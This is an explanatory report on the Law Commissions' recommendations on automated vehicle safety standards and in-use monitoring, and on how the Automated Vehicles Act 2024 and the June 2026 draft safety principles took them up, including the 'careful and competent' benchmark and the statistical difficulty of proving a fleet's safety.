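# The Law Commissions' recommendations on automated vehicle safety standards and in-use monitoring

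## What did the Law Commissions recommend, and what has become of it?

Great Britain's new law on self-driving vehicles comes largely from one report, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2022). The Commissions, one for England and Wales and the other for Scotland, are independent public bodies that recommend legal reforms, which governments may accept or reject. On 26 January 2022 they made 75 joint recommendations on automated vehicles, meaning vehicles that can drive themselves for at least part of a journey without a person controlling or monitoring them. Parliament enacted a version of these recommendations in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Large parts of the Act have yet to take effect, and in late 2026 the self-driving taxis carrying passengers in London still have a licensed driver in the front seat.

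### The review

The work began in 2018 at the request of the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, a government unit that reports to the Secretary of State for Transport. The Centre wanted to know who should count as the driver of an automated vehicle, how to divide civil and criminal responsibility between a person and a driving system, and how to protect other road users. The terms of reference excluded the question of whether automation is desirable and, for the most part, data protection, cybersecurity and land use. Nobody had previously asked the Law Commissions to reform the law in anticipation of a technology, so they left regulators more discretion than they would need for a mature industry.

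The Law Commissions consulted three times. The first paper, in November 2018, covered safety assurance, liability and the adaptation of road rules, and drew 178 written responses. The second, in October 2019, covered passenger services with no responsible person on board. Many of its 109 respondents objected that the proposed distinctions between passenger, freight and private vehicles were too complex to apply, and the Law Commissions replaced them with a single licensing scheme. The third paper, in December 2020, set out a whole regulatory framework and drew 117 responses. In all, the Law Commissions received 404 responses and held more than 350 meetings.

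### The problem and the three new legal roles

Road safety law in Britain works chiefly by holding drivers to account, for example by prosecuting or penalising those who speed or run red lights. When software does the driving, blaming anyone in the driving seat makes little sense. In the summary that accompanied the report, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission cited research on the "problem of passivity": people find it harder to monitor a task than to perform it, and once their attention has left the road they have limited ability to respond to events.

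Something had to take over the driver's part in keeping vehicles safe throughout their working lives, and checks before sale could not do this alone. The Highway Code, the official guide to British road rules, changed 14 times between 2016 and 2019, so a vehicle that drives lawfully when it leaves the factory may not do so a year later.

The Law Commissions therefore proposed three new legal actors. An authorised self-driving entity is the manufacturer, software developer or partnership between the two that puts a vehicle forward for authorisation and is responsible for how it drives. A user-in-charge is the person in the driving seat while the vehicle drives itself. They must be qualified and fit to drive, because the vehicle may require them to take over, but they are immune from prosecution for how it drives until then. They keep a driver's other duties, such as arranging insurance and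 making sure children wear seat belts. If a journey has no user-in-charge, a licensed organisation called a no-user-in-charge operator oversees it.

Compensation for victims needed less work because the Law Commissions judged the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 "good enough for now". Under that Act, the insurer already pays for injury or damage that a vehicle causes while driving itself, and the victim does not have to prove fault.

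### One vehicle's path through the scheme

A car with software that can drive it only on motorways would, like any new vehicle, first need technical approval. The manufacturer could get the driving system approved either under a regulation of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, which many countries recognise, or under a new domestic scheme. The car as a whole would then need the British approval that has replaced the European Union's for most motor vehicles. The manufacturer could then sell the car, but nobody could lawfully use it as a self-driving one. A UN regulation for systems that steer and control speed within a motorway lane had entered into force in 2021, and the Law Commissions treated approval under it as only the first step.

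The second stage is authorisation. Technical approval largely means checking systems against a specification, but the authorisation authority would look more widely at the vehicle and the company behind it. It would apply a legal test of whether the feature can control the car safely and legally even if no individual is monitoring the road, the vehicle or the way it drives. The applicant would have to demonstrate this in a safety case, a reasoned argument with supporting evidence, and submit an equality impact assessment. The applicant would also have to show that it had been closely involved in assessing the car's safety, and that it had the skill and money to keep the car up to date, respond to regulatory action and organise a recall.

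Under the Law Commissions' recommendations, a self-driving feature may hand control back to a person by issuing a "transition demand", for example when a motorway system meets a problem it cannot handle. The demand must combine light, sound and vibration, and give the user enough time to work out what is happening outside the car. Reviews suggested that ten seconds may be adequate, but the Law Commissions found no clear evidence and left each applicant to justify its own figure. If the user does not respond, the car must reduce the danger, at least by coming to a controlled stop in its lane. The user should not have to respond to anything other than a transition demand, even a burst tyre or an ambulance siren.

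Once satisfied, the authority would authorise the car, register the applicant as its authorised self-driving entity, and specify each self-driving feature and the conditions in which it may operate. These conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain, can include road type, speed and weather. The authority would also state whether each feature needs a user-in-charge. Authorisation attaches to the vehicle because consultees had insisted that a driving system is safe only if its maker has embedded it safely in a particular vehicle. The Law Commissions expected the Vehicle Certification Agency, which already approves new vehicle types, to act as the authority at first.

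Suppose the owner then joins a motorway, switches the feature on and becomes a user-in-charge, and the car breaks the speed limit. An in-use regulator would take the matter up with the authorised self-driving entity to find out what went wrong and stop it from happening again, instead of the police prosecuting the person in the seat. The regulator's powers would run from informal warnings to withdrawal of the authorisation. The Law Commissions had in mind the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, the government body that already handles vehicle recalls. Recommendations 18 to 33 cover this stage of the car's life, including the regulator's duty to compare automated with conventional driving (19 and 20), the investigation of traffic infractions (21 and 22), sanctions (24 to 28) and the investigation of collisions (32).

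Recommendations 6 and 7 concern a safety standard that would be used both before and after a car reaches the road. The Secretary of State for Transport would publish the standard, which would have to include a comparison with human drivers. The authorisation authority would take it into account when deciding whether to let a car drive itself, and the in-use regulator would later collect data to find out whether self-driving vehicles were meeting it. The Law Commissions considered the level of the standard a political question for ministers.

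All of this depends on companies telling regulators the truth. The Law Commissions proposed criminal offences for entities and operators that mislead regulators or conceal information relevant to safety. They also proposed a more serious offence where the concealment leads to death or serious injury.

A driverless taxi would need authorisation for use without a user-in-charge, and its operator would need a licence and its own safety case. The operator's staff would respond to alerts, usually from a remote control room. They would not watch the road continuously, since a vehicle that relies on someone doing so is not self-driving. In a short overview of their report, the Law Commissions noted, among other difficulties, that it is hard to judge distance on a flat screen and that remote staff report boredom, inattention and motion sickness. Because there was so little experience to draw on,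 they recommended an interim permit for passenger services of this kind. This was the first part of the scheme that the government put into practice.

### From report to Act

The Law Commissions left it to the UK, Scottish and Welsh governments to decide what to do next. In *Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced*, the Law Commission's news release accompanying the report, Trudy Harrison, then a transport minister, promised a response "in due course". The UK government committed to new legislation in a policy paper in August 2022, and the Automated Vehicles Act received Royal Assent on 20 May 2024. The Act uses the Law Commissions' names for the three legal actors. The safety standard took the form of a statement of safety principles, which section 2 requires ministers to prepare.

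The Act left much of the detail to regulations and guidance. In June 2025 the government called for evidence on the safety principles. On 10 June it announced that it would bring forward the permits for passenger services, so small pilots could start before the rest of the Act was ready. In December 2025 the transport minister Simon Lightwood (2025), in *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, announced a second and much broader call for evidence, covering topics from approval and authorisation to in-use regulation, sanctions and no-blame investigation of incidents. It closed on 5 March 2026, according to JD Supra's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain*.

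The permit regulations went before Parliament on 23 April 2026 (Lightwood, *Automated passenger services permitting scheme*, 2026), and the pilot scheme opened in May. On 17 June the government published draft safety principles and invited comments until 9 September (*Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety*, 2026). Ministers intend to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

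### What is in force

Only Part 7 took effect when the Act passed, according to the explanatory notes to the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. The Secretary of State must set start dates for nearly everything else by regulations. Digital Policy Alert's database of technology regulation covers the January 2026 changes in *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force* and the May changes in another entry. *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, gives the next date.

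| Date | Provisions | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May 2024 | Part 7 | General matters, such as disclosure of information and the power to make regulations |
| 1 January 2026 | Sections 55 and 56 | Existing offences of tampering with vehicles, and rules on vehicle parts, now cover software |
| 15 May 2026 | Most of Part 5, and section 93 | Permits for automated passenger services; information from traffic authorities about road restrictions |
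| 7 January 2027 | Regulations under section 78 | Limits on the terms that companies may use to market vehicles as self-driving |
| Second half of 2027 (intended) | Full implementation | Includes authorisation and the licensing of no-user-in-charge operators |

Section 84, on civil sanctions for breaches of the permit scheme, is one of the exceptions to the May 2026 entry.

The pilots have therefore arrived before the safety system that the Law Commissions designed for them. The government's guidance for local authorities, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), describes the interim arrangements. The Vehicle Certification Agency assesses whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, and the vehicle is then listed under the 2018 Act instead of being authorised. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency decides on the permit and monitors the service. Because authorised self-driving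 entities and licensed operators do not yet exist, the permit holder and its partners take on duties that those bodies will later have, including software updates, maintenance and responding to problems on the road. The first permits will last about 12 to 18 months, according to Digital Policy Alert's summary of the regulations, although the legal maximum is five years.

### What is on the roads

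Uber and Wayve, a British developer of self-driving software, began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September 2026. In law the cars are ordinary minicabs, although Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) introduced the service as the city's first self-driving taxi service. According to Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, Transport for London (TfL), the capital's transport authority, licensed the cars as private hire vehicles. A licensed driver must sit at the wheel, ready to intervene, and stays legally responsible for the whole journey. TfL approved up to 15 vehicles for a one-year supervised trial, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*, and 12 were available at the launch.

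The route to a driverless service was open by then, but no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the permit process when the Uber and Wayve service started, Popa reported. The cars still had drivers at the start of November, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026).

The government had promised driverless taxis in London by spring 2026, and people disagree about why they are late. Anonymous sources told the *Financial Times* that TfL had refused to produce the guidelines that companies needed. Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*, found that the causes were more complicated and involved disputes inside TfL, political rivalry at City Hall and the limits of the technology. The guidelines matter because a taxi-like service cannot get a permit without the consent of the local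 licensing authority, which in London is TfL. In October 2026 the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) noted that TfL had promised guidance on how it would decide whether to consent, but had given no date for it.

In theory, the missing guidance need not delay applicants, because an authority has six weeks to answer a formal request and its silence after that counts as consent. But a refusal with written reasons ends the application, and the legislation provides no specific right of appeal, so a company has good reason to learn TfL's criteria before it applies.

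Work elsewhere in Britain is at an earlier stage. In September, Business Quarter's *Nissan takes autonomous driving research onto UK roads* (2026) reported that Nissan is taking a £3 million research project onto public roads in Cambridge. The project uses a specially equipped Leaf electric car to study how driverless passenger services might fit into an existing transport network.

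## How safe must a self-driving vehicle be, and who should decide?

Even very good driving carries some risk, so whoever sets a safety standard for self-driving vehicles must decide how much risk is acceptable. The Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission used the usual definition, under which a thing is safe if people judge its remaining risks to be acceptable. That judgement depends on more than the size of the risk. People tolerate less danger from things that are new or imposed on them, as self-driving cars are for pedestrians, than from things that are familiar or that they have chosen.

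### Three possible standards

In their third consultation paper, the Law Commissions asked which of three standards a self-driving vehicle should meet, and received 89 answers. The table lists the standards in the Law Commissions' order, from most to least demanding.

| Standard | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| As safe as a competent and careful human driver | 22 | 25% |
| As safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident | 5 | 6% |
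| Safer overall than the average human driver | 24 | 27% |
| A variation on these, or another approach | 38 | 43% |

Competent and careful drivers cause very few crashes, far fewer than the average driver, because the average covers everyone on the road, including people who are distracted, drowsy, drunk, drugged or disqualified. The few supporters of the "fault accident" standard liked it mainly because it seemed easier to measure.

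The argument for a low bar is that it would allow self-driving vehicles onto the roads sooner. Vehicles only 5 or 10% safer than human drivers would save some lives straight away, and the technology would improve with use. Five AI, a developer, warned that a very high initial standard would be impossible to reach and to prove before deployment. The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders predicted that the delay would cause "needless casualties". Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggested starting at about 5% better than human drivers and raising the requirement by another 5% every other year.

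The case for a high safety standard starts from how society treats bad driving. Between 2009 and 2018, courts in England and Wales imprisoned 3,214 people for causing death or serious injury by driving. When software is driving, there is no driver to imprison, and under the Law Commissions' scheme a regulator would suspend an authorisation only if the vehicles fell below the published standard. If that standard were set at the level of the average driver, a fleet could occasionally cause the sort of crash that a drunk driver causes and still meet it, so such crashes would become an accepted part of the system.

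These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because if a few crashes of that kind turned the public against self-driving vehicles, the lives that early deployment was meant to save would also be lost.

Some respondents considered all three standards too low. Transport for London wanted vehicles to be safer than a competent and careful driver and to keep improving. The accountancy firm KPMG noted that machine learning can magnify an error in a way that does not happen with human error. Thatcham Research, which tests vehicles for insurers, proposed comparing self-driving vehicles with a competent driver using the most advanced driver assistance on sale in the UK.

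### Why the Law Commissions left the choice to ministers

Nobody in the review argued that the economic or social benefits of automation would justify more road injuries. Opinion was otherwise split on how safe the vehicles must be, and more engineering evidence would not have settled the disagreement, which was about the risks the public should have to bear. The Law Commissions called the choice of standard "essentially a political question, best taken by ministers", and most consultees agreed. The Faculty of Advocates, the professional body for Scottish advocates, thought that accountable politicians should make the decision. It also doubted that a single sentence in an Act could define the standard, and suggested requiring the Secretary of State to publish a standard.

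Many consultees did not want politicians ruling on individual vehicles. The Law Commissions therefore recommended that ministers set the policy and regulators apply it with expert help.

Recommendation 6 would require ministers to publish a measurable safety standard, including a comparison with the harm that human drivers cause in Great Britain. Recommendation 7 would require both regulators to "have regard" to that standard, which means they could lawfully depart from it only for cogent and compelling reasons.

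The Law Commissions expected automated driving, at a minimum, to cause fewer deaths and injuries than human drivers in Britain do. They specified Britain because some American states and EU countries have road death rates more than four times as high, so a vehicle could be safer than the average driver in one of those places and still make British roads more dangerous. Ministers could ask for more, for example by raising the standard every five years, or by excluding from the comparison harm caused by drivers who were unlicensed, disqualified, drugged or over the alcohol limit.

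### How "careful and competent" got into the Act

The standard of a competent and careful driver comes from the criminal law on driving. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, a person drives carelessly if their driving falls below what would be expected of such a driver, and dangerously if it falls far below that level and the danger would be obvious to a competent and careful driver. Part 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies the same test to someone who has just stopped being a user-in-charge.

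In its August 2022 policy paper, the government proposed holding self-driving vehicles to this standard too. Among respondents, 56% were in favour and 39% against, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles: statement of safety principles consultation* (2026). In September 2023 the House of Commons Transport Committee called the proposed standard "too weak and too vague". The government refused to set a clearer threshold, as the committee noted in UK Parliament's *Self-driving vehicles*.

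The Automated Vehicles Bill did not originally contain the phrase "careful and competent". It required only that the safety principles aim at better road safety overall. Lord Tunnicliffe, a Labour peer who had once run a railway, objected to this in the House of Lords on 10 January 2024 (Parallel Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Bill [HL] Debate* (2024)). He argued that an improvement of 1 or 2% on the average driver would satisfy the Bill, and he proposed what he called the "toddler test". He said that a self-driving vehicle would one day kill a small child, and somebody would have to face the mother. If a careful and competent driver would also have hit the child, they could at least tell the mother that it was not because of the automation.

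The minister, Lord Davies of Gower, shared the ambition but would not write it into the Bill. He argued that the right level of safety depends on what risk the public accepts, so it belonged in guidance that ministers could revise after consultation. He changed course four weeks later, on 6 February, when, according to Parallel Parliament (2024), he told peers that it was reasonable for Parliament to expect to "set the parameters" and put forward the government's own amendment. In the same debate, a peer who supported the amendment called the benchmark "a high standard but not an infinite standard".

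Section 2 of the Act gives the principles two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads in Great Britain should be safer with the vehicles than without them. Ministers must consult organisations representing the industry, road users and road safety, and the statement takes effect only if both Houses of Parliament approve it. The Law Commissions had left the level of safety entirely to ministers, but Parliament set a minimum that ministers can exceed. The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety (PACTS, 2024), a road safety charity, welcomed the wording as "a high bar".

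The legal test is whether a vehicle can travel to an "acceptably safe standard". The Secretary of State must have "particular regard" to the statement when applying that test to each vehicle, but the statement does not determine the outcome.

### The draft statement of June 2026

The government's draft requires vehicles to reach a level of safety "equivalent to" that of careful and competent human drivers, the minimum the Act allows. In its consultation paper, the Department for Transport gave several reasons for not setting a higher standard. No agreed definition of one exists. A UN regulation on automated driving systems, expected to come into force in early 2027 if adopted, uses "competent and careful" as its general benchmark, so a stricter British rule could add to what developers must do elsewhere. The department expected this to delay deployment and its safety benefits.

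The government does not appear to have published a response to the consultation yet.

The draft defines the benchmark as a set of behaviours. When the government called for evidence in 2025, most respondents to the question described careful and competent driving by listing what such drivers do, and the department grouped their answers into five themes. It then added principles for matters specific to automated vehicles. The ten draft principles cover the following subjects.

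| Theme | What a self-driving vehicle should do (principle number) |
|---|---|
| Rules and control | Follow traffic law and the Highway Code (1); stay under control at all times (2) |
| Hazards and conditions | Predict, detect and respond to hazards (3); adapt to the road and the weather (4) |
| Other people | Behave predictably (5); interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk (7), and with the emergency services (8) |
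| Overall effect | Improve road safety for everyone (6) |
| Limits and location | Drive itself only within its design limits (9); suit the territory where it will operate (10) |

If a football rolls out from between parked cars on a residential street with a 30 mph limit, a careful driver expects a child to follow and slows down before seeing one. A self-driving vehicle that continued at 30 mph until its sensors detected the child would obey the speed limit but fall short of principle 3, which covers predicting hazards as well as detecting them.

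Deciding how much the vehicle should slow down is harder. The Highway Code gives a typical stopping distance of 23 metres at 30 mph, and the car covers 9 of those metres before the driver brakes. Software that reacted almost instantly would need little more than the other 14 metres, so it could go faster than a careful person and still stop in the same space. The draft's call for "safe, timely and contextually appropriate action" leaves open whether the vehicle should match the person's speed or only the person's margin of safety. Principle 5 favours slowing down, because other people on the street will expect it.

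The whole approach rests on the department's assumption that if each vehicle behaves as careful and competent drivers do, the vehicles collectively will be as safe as those drivers, and road safety will improve. This is plausible, but it is not the comparison of harm that the Law Commissions recommended. The department decided against a numerical target, partly because for some time there will be too little British data to test one.

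### Objections to the benchmark

Critics have called the phrase "careful and competent" vague since it was first proposed. In a Commons committee debate in March 2024, an MP who welcomed the phrase warned that the courts would end up interpreting other loose terms in the Bill, such as "acceptably safe". According to the department's summary of the 80 responses to its 2025 call for evidence, a few respondents made a similar complaint about the benchmark itself. They pointed out that case law sets no absolute standard for careless or dangerous driving, and so none for careful and competent driving.

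Lord Tunnicliffe replied that a broad legal duty can work well in practice. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires risks to be as low as is reasonably practicable, and he credited it with a tremendous effect on safety in construction and manufacturing. Regulators can also define "careful and competent" more exactly. The Dutch vehicle authority, which is working on an assessment for automated lane-keeping systems, defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. In Britain, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency and the Vehicle Certification Agency have adapted the framework that driving examiners use into a set of competencies for automated vehicles, initially for commercial pilot schemes. This kind of document may do more than the ten principles to determine how well a vehicle has to drive, since the draft statement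 contains no pass marks.

Other respondents in 2025 thought the standard too low for machines, because software does not get tired or drunk and its sensors can look in every direction at once. One suggestion was that vehicles should respond faster than the 1.6 seconds that, according to respondents, courts consider reasonable for a human driver to perceive a danger and respond. Some feared that only matching careful humans would imply that the government accepts current deaths and injuries. Others argued that a higher standard would raise costs, keep smaller companies out of the market and slow deployment, and one warned that it might produce cars so cautious that they provoked other drivers.

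The call for evidence produced no clear definition of "careful and competent", which weakens the department's point that nobody has defined a higher standard. Many of the behaviours that respondents associated with a higher standard also appeared in their descriptions of the lower one. The choice between "equivalent" and "higher" may therefore make little practical difference as long as assessors judge vehicles by behaviour. It would matter much more if regulators started comparing injury rates.

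There is some evidence that machines can drive considerably more safely than ordinary drivers. The department cited research by Waymo, the American robotaxi company, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel. This supports people who think equivalence is too low a standard. But the research compares Waymo's vehicles with something closer to the average American driver than to a careful British one, and it covers only one company.

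A more basic objection is that the test was written to judge human fault. A court uses it to judge how one person drove on one occasion, whereas an authority approving software has to predict how a whole fleet will drive. Some respondents noted that automated vehicles may vary less than people do and so be consistently wrong in a particular situation. Several industry respondents considered the comparison with humans unnecessary because manufacturers will have to submit a safety case under the UN regulation.

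That does not remove the comparison with human drivers, because the UN regulation includes it too. After a fatal crash, people are likely to ask whether a good driver would have avoided it, whatever method the engineers used. Principle 10 of the draft partly adapts the test to fleets. Under it, any comparison with human drivers, or data taken from them, should sufficiently represent drivers in Great Britain who are unimpaired, not distracted and following the rules. Researchers could in principle identify and study such drivers, unlike the imaginary driver of the criminal law.

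### What the public workshops found

The government also wanted to know what the phrase means to people outside the industry, so it commissioned six workshops. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), by the consultancies DG Cities and Reed Mobility, describes them. Leicester, Stirling and the area around Acle, a village in Norfolk, each had one workshop for drivers and one for non-drivers. The 84 participants heard from an expert, discussed road casualty figures and worked through driving scenarios. They completed surveys before and after.

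Before the workshops, 38% of respondents considered "careful and competent" a reasonable way to judge automated vehicles, and 45% were unsure. Afterwards, 73% considered it reasonable. The share who agreed that the same standard could apply to humans and machines rose from 55% to 89%.

The explanation participants received probably accounts for part of this. Many had found the phrase vague, and one complained of "15 different opinions about what it means". They liked it more after seeing a chart that placed careful and competent driving well above the average, as a "golden standard". Even then they disagreed about how many people drive that well, suggesting anything from the top 5% of drivers to half of them. Most drivers thought that the majority of people on British roads met the standard, but nobody in the Leicester group of non-drivers thought so.

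Participants also applied it strictly. When shown a crash scenario, they rarely accepted any excuse and tended to assume that a careful and competent driver would have avoided the collision. This is a problem for the toddler test, which works only if people can accept that some crashes would have happened anyway.

The workshops did not use a representative sample, and the researchers recommended a national survey to test the wording. Earlier research by DG Cities had suggested that a standard higher than "careful and competent" could significantly increase public support.

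The participants largely agreed with the Law Commissions about who should set the standard. They thought government should do it and did not want companies to "mark their own homework". When asked which evidence of safety they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audits, 16 chose real-world figures on collisions and injuries, and only 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent driver.

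### Fairness between groups of road users

Casualties could fall overall but rise for some people, for example if cars became much safer for their occupants but slightly more dangerous for cyclists. Transport for London told the Law Commissions that 3,147 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were killed or seriously injured in the capital in 2019, compared with 575 car occupants. Groups representing vulnerable road users, including horse riders, asked that no existing group should face greater risks than it does now. The Law Commissions expected the published standard to reflect this, and suggested that it could include specific measures of the risk to disabled people.

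The Act has no separate fairness test for the safety principles, but Lord Davies promised in February 2024 that the statement would include an explicit principle on equality and fairness. In the 2025 call for evidence, 85% of the 59 people and organisations who answered the question supported such a principle. Several respondents worried that the vehicles' sensors might not recognise children, wheelchair users and people with guide dogs. Others pointed to facial recognition systems that have failed to recognise non-white faces properly.

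Principle 6 of the draft is weaker than what those groups asked for. It would have vehicles avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", which could allow a proportionate increase. Elsewhere in the consultation paper, the department wrote that better overall safety should not come at the expense of any group. Lord Davies had also suggested that the statement could require developers to train their systems on data representing different sectors of society. The draft has no such requirement, although under principle 7, vehicles should be considerate around children, older adults and disabled people.

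## How can anyone tell whether the vehicles are safe enough once they are on the road?

Before a self-driving vehicle enters service, assessors can test how it handles chosen situations in simulation, on a track or in road trials, but they cannot measure how often it will hurt people. The Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission therefore expected the published safety standard to matter mainly after deployment. If vehicles met the standard, a regulator could reassure the public after a crash that the vehicles were still safe overall. If they kept failing it, the regulator could demand improvements or take them off the road.

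Before deployment, the standard would do little more than set expectations, for example when the authorisation authority decided whether to accept a very rare danger, such as an aircraft landing on a motorway. HORIBA MIRA, a vehicle engineering and testing company, told the Law Commissions that nobody could have compared the accident rates of railways and canals before railways were in wide use.

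### How many miles a comparison takes

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research organisation RAND, worked out how far self-driving vehicles would have to travel to prove their safety. The simplest case is a fleet that never kills anyone. If F is the human death rate per mile and C is the level of confidence required, the number of death-free miles needed is:

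n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

Britain has had roughly five road deaths per billion vehicle miles in recent years, so F is about 0.000000005. For 95% confidence, n is about 600 million miles. Human drivers would cause three deaths on average over that distance, with about a 5% chance of causing none.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 27 years to cover 600 million miles. The 15 cars that Transport for London approved for the Uber and Wayve trial would take about 180 years. One death during that driving would raise the distance needed to about 950 million miles.

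This calculation uses the average driver as its benchmark, but the Act uses a careful and competent driver. If careful and competent drivers caused half as many deaths per mile, the fleet would need to drive 1.2 billion miles without a death to show that it was safer than they are.

Kalra and Paddock also considered fleets that do have crashes. The table gives their results for American roads, where human drivers had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

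| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if nothing goes wrong | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The Law Commissions misinterpreted one of these figures. They wrote that it would take 8.8 billion miles to show that automated driving caused 20% fewer deaths than the American average, but that is the distance needed to estimate a fleet's death rate to within 20%. An 80% chance of detecting a real 20% improvement requires 11 billion miles, and a 50% chance requires about 5 billion.

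The mistake does not affect the Law Commissions' conclusion, because no developer could drive either distance before launch. Small improvements are even harder to prove. Confirming a 5% reduction in deaths, the sort of margin some respondents had suggested as a starting point, would take 215 billion miles.

Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so safety can be assessed from them sooner, but they are recorded less completely. Kalra and Paddock cited an estimate that American figures miss 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes. Human driving also changes during the test. The American death rate, for example, fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013.

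### What the Law Commissions wanted a regulator to measure

Recommendation 18 called for a statutory scheme in which an in-use regulator would monitor the safety of authorised vehicles, investigate infractions and enforce its decisions. Of the 63 respondents to this proposal, 56 agreed, seven made other comments and nobody disagreed.

Recommendation 19 would require the regulator to collect and analyse data on whether automated driving met the published standard, publish its findings, and explore different ways of measuring safety. Recommendation 20 would give it the power to obtain data from authorised self-driving entities and no-user-in-charge operators. The Law Commissions wanted it to look beyond crashes that happen while the software is driving, since a person might crash just after taking back control or because they wrongly believed the system was on.

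The regulator would study both lagging measures, which count harm such as deaths and injuries, and leading measures, such as hard braking and traffic infractions, which show danger before anyone is hurt. Hard braking and infractions are common enough to give quick results, but they help only if they predict injuries. A vehicle that brakes hard more often than people do may be driving badly, or it may be avoiding collisions that a person would have had. Injury figures are easier to interpret but take much longer to build up.

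Both kinds of measure need a fair comparison with human driving. Respondents noted that buses are much safer than motor vehicles in general, so a self-driving bus should be compared with other buses. Motorways are safer per mile than other roads, so a car that drives itself only on motorways should be compared with human drivers on motorways. TRL, a transport research company, suggested in a joint response that regulators could predict a collision rate per million miles, taking account of the type of road.

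British statistics are reliable on deaths but less so on minor collisions, which makes it difficult to tell whether automated vehicles are safe enough. Monitoring devices in ordinary cars could fill the gap, but the RAC Foundation, a motoring research charity, insisted that drivers should know about any monitoring and consent to it.

The Law Commissions gave the regulator three other tasks related to safety in use:

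- **Information for users (Recommendation 23).** The regulator could require companies to give owners, users-in-charge and registered keepers clear information throughout a vehicle's life. Existing product safety law deals mainly with warnings on the product and its initial marketing. The Law Commissions decided against compulsory extra training because there was too little experience on which to base a standard test.
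- **Outside engagement (Recommendation 30).** The regulator would have a duty to involve road user groups, local traffic authorities, the emergency services and experts. Of the 55 respondents, 26 wanted an advisory committee and 14 a duty to consult, with some wanting both. The Law Commissions left the method to the regulator.
- **Cybersecurity (Recommendation 33).** The regulator would encourage good practice and could use its safety powers when weak security created a danger. Of 54 respondents, 49 agreed that it should be responsible for this. The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders was worried about duplicating an existing UN regulation.

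### Who will do the monitoring

The Law Commissions also asked whether the body that authorises vehicles should monitor them afterwards. Of 63 respondents, 29 wanted separate bodies, 15 wanted a single one and 19 gave other answers. Those who wanted separate bodies worried about conflicts of interest. The Bar Council, which represents barristers, preferred a single body because there were few specialists and, with two agencies, some problems could be dealt with by neither. The Law Commissions made no recommendation, so that ministers could reallocate the work as they gained experience.

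The government now thinks the in-use regulator will probably not be a single body, according to the call for evidence that Lightwood announced in December 2025. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency and the Vehicle Certification Agency are likely to take on many of its main responsibilities. The Vehicle Certification Agency will also authorise the vehicles. This arrangement has some of the disadvantages of both a combined regulator and separate ones, because the agency may have to review its own decisions and problems could still be missed by both agencies.

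Section 38 of the Act requires the Secretary of State to make "effective and proportionate" arrangements to monitor and assess the general performance of authorised vehicles, including how far it is consistent with the statement of safety principles. The Secretary of State must publish conclusions every year.

The change from regulator to minister may make little practical difference, because the agencies act in the minister's name. But it means that the minister who sets the standard and authorises the vehicles also reports on whether they have met it, and section 38 does not require an independent check of the report. The section also omits the duties to explore different measures and engage with outside groups that the Law Commissions recommended.

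If the government implements the whole Act in the second half of 2027, as it intends, the first report under section 38 cannot appear before the second half of 2028. Each reporting period lasts 12 months, and the first begins in the month when the first authorisation takes effect. Section 38 covers only authorised vehicles, so it does not apply to pilot services that run under permits without authorisation.

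### Where the data will come from

Most of the data will have to come from companies. Under section 14 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, regulations can require self-driving entities and operators to collect information and share it with the government, other public authorities or private businesses such as insurers. The regulations must state the purpose of any sharing.

Section 17 lets the Secretary of State demand specific information by notice, but only for purposes such as checking compliance or investigating an infraction. The Secretary of State can reuse this information for the annual report, but cannot issue a notice just to fill a gap in the statistics. The quality of routine monitoring will therefore depend heavily on what ministers require under section 14.

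Companies will not know about everything their vehicles do wrong. As the Law Commissions noted, a company whose software has missed a change in the speed limit may not realise that its vehicles are speeding. Section 40 allows ministers to require the police, highway authorities, councils and Transport for London to report incidents they learn of through their work. These reports must focus on incidents that might justify enforcement action, so they will not provide comparable data on human drivers. The government may also use camera footage and complaints from the public.

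The UN regulation on automated driving systems, due in early 2027 if countries adopt it, would add another source of safety information by requiring manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service. Manufacturers would have to submit initial notifications, short-term reports and periodic reports. In December 2025, countries were still negotiating the reports' contents and deadlines.

The reports would go to the authority that approved the vehicle type, which in the UK is the Vehicle Certification Agency. For a vehicle approved abroad, that authority could be foreign, and British regulators would need another way to get the information. The government has said it is working to streamline reporting between the different bodies.

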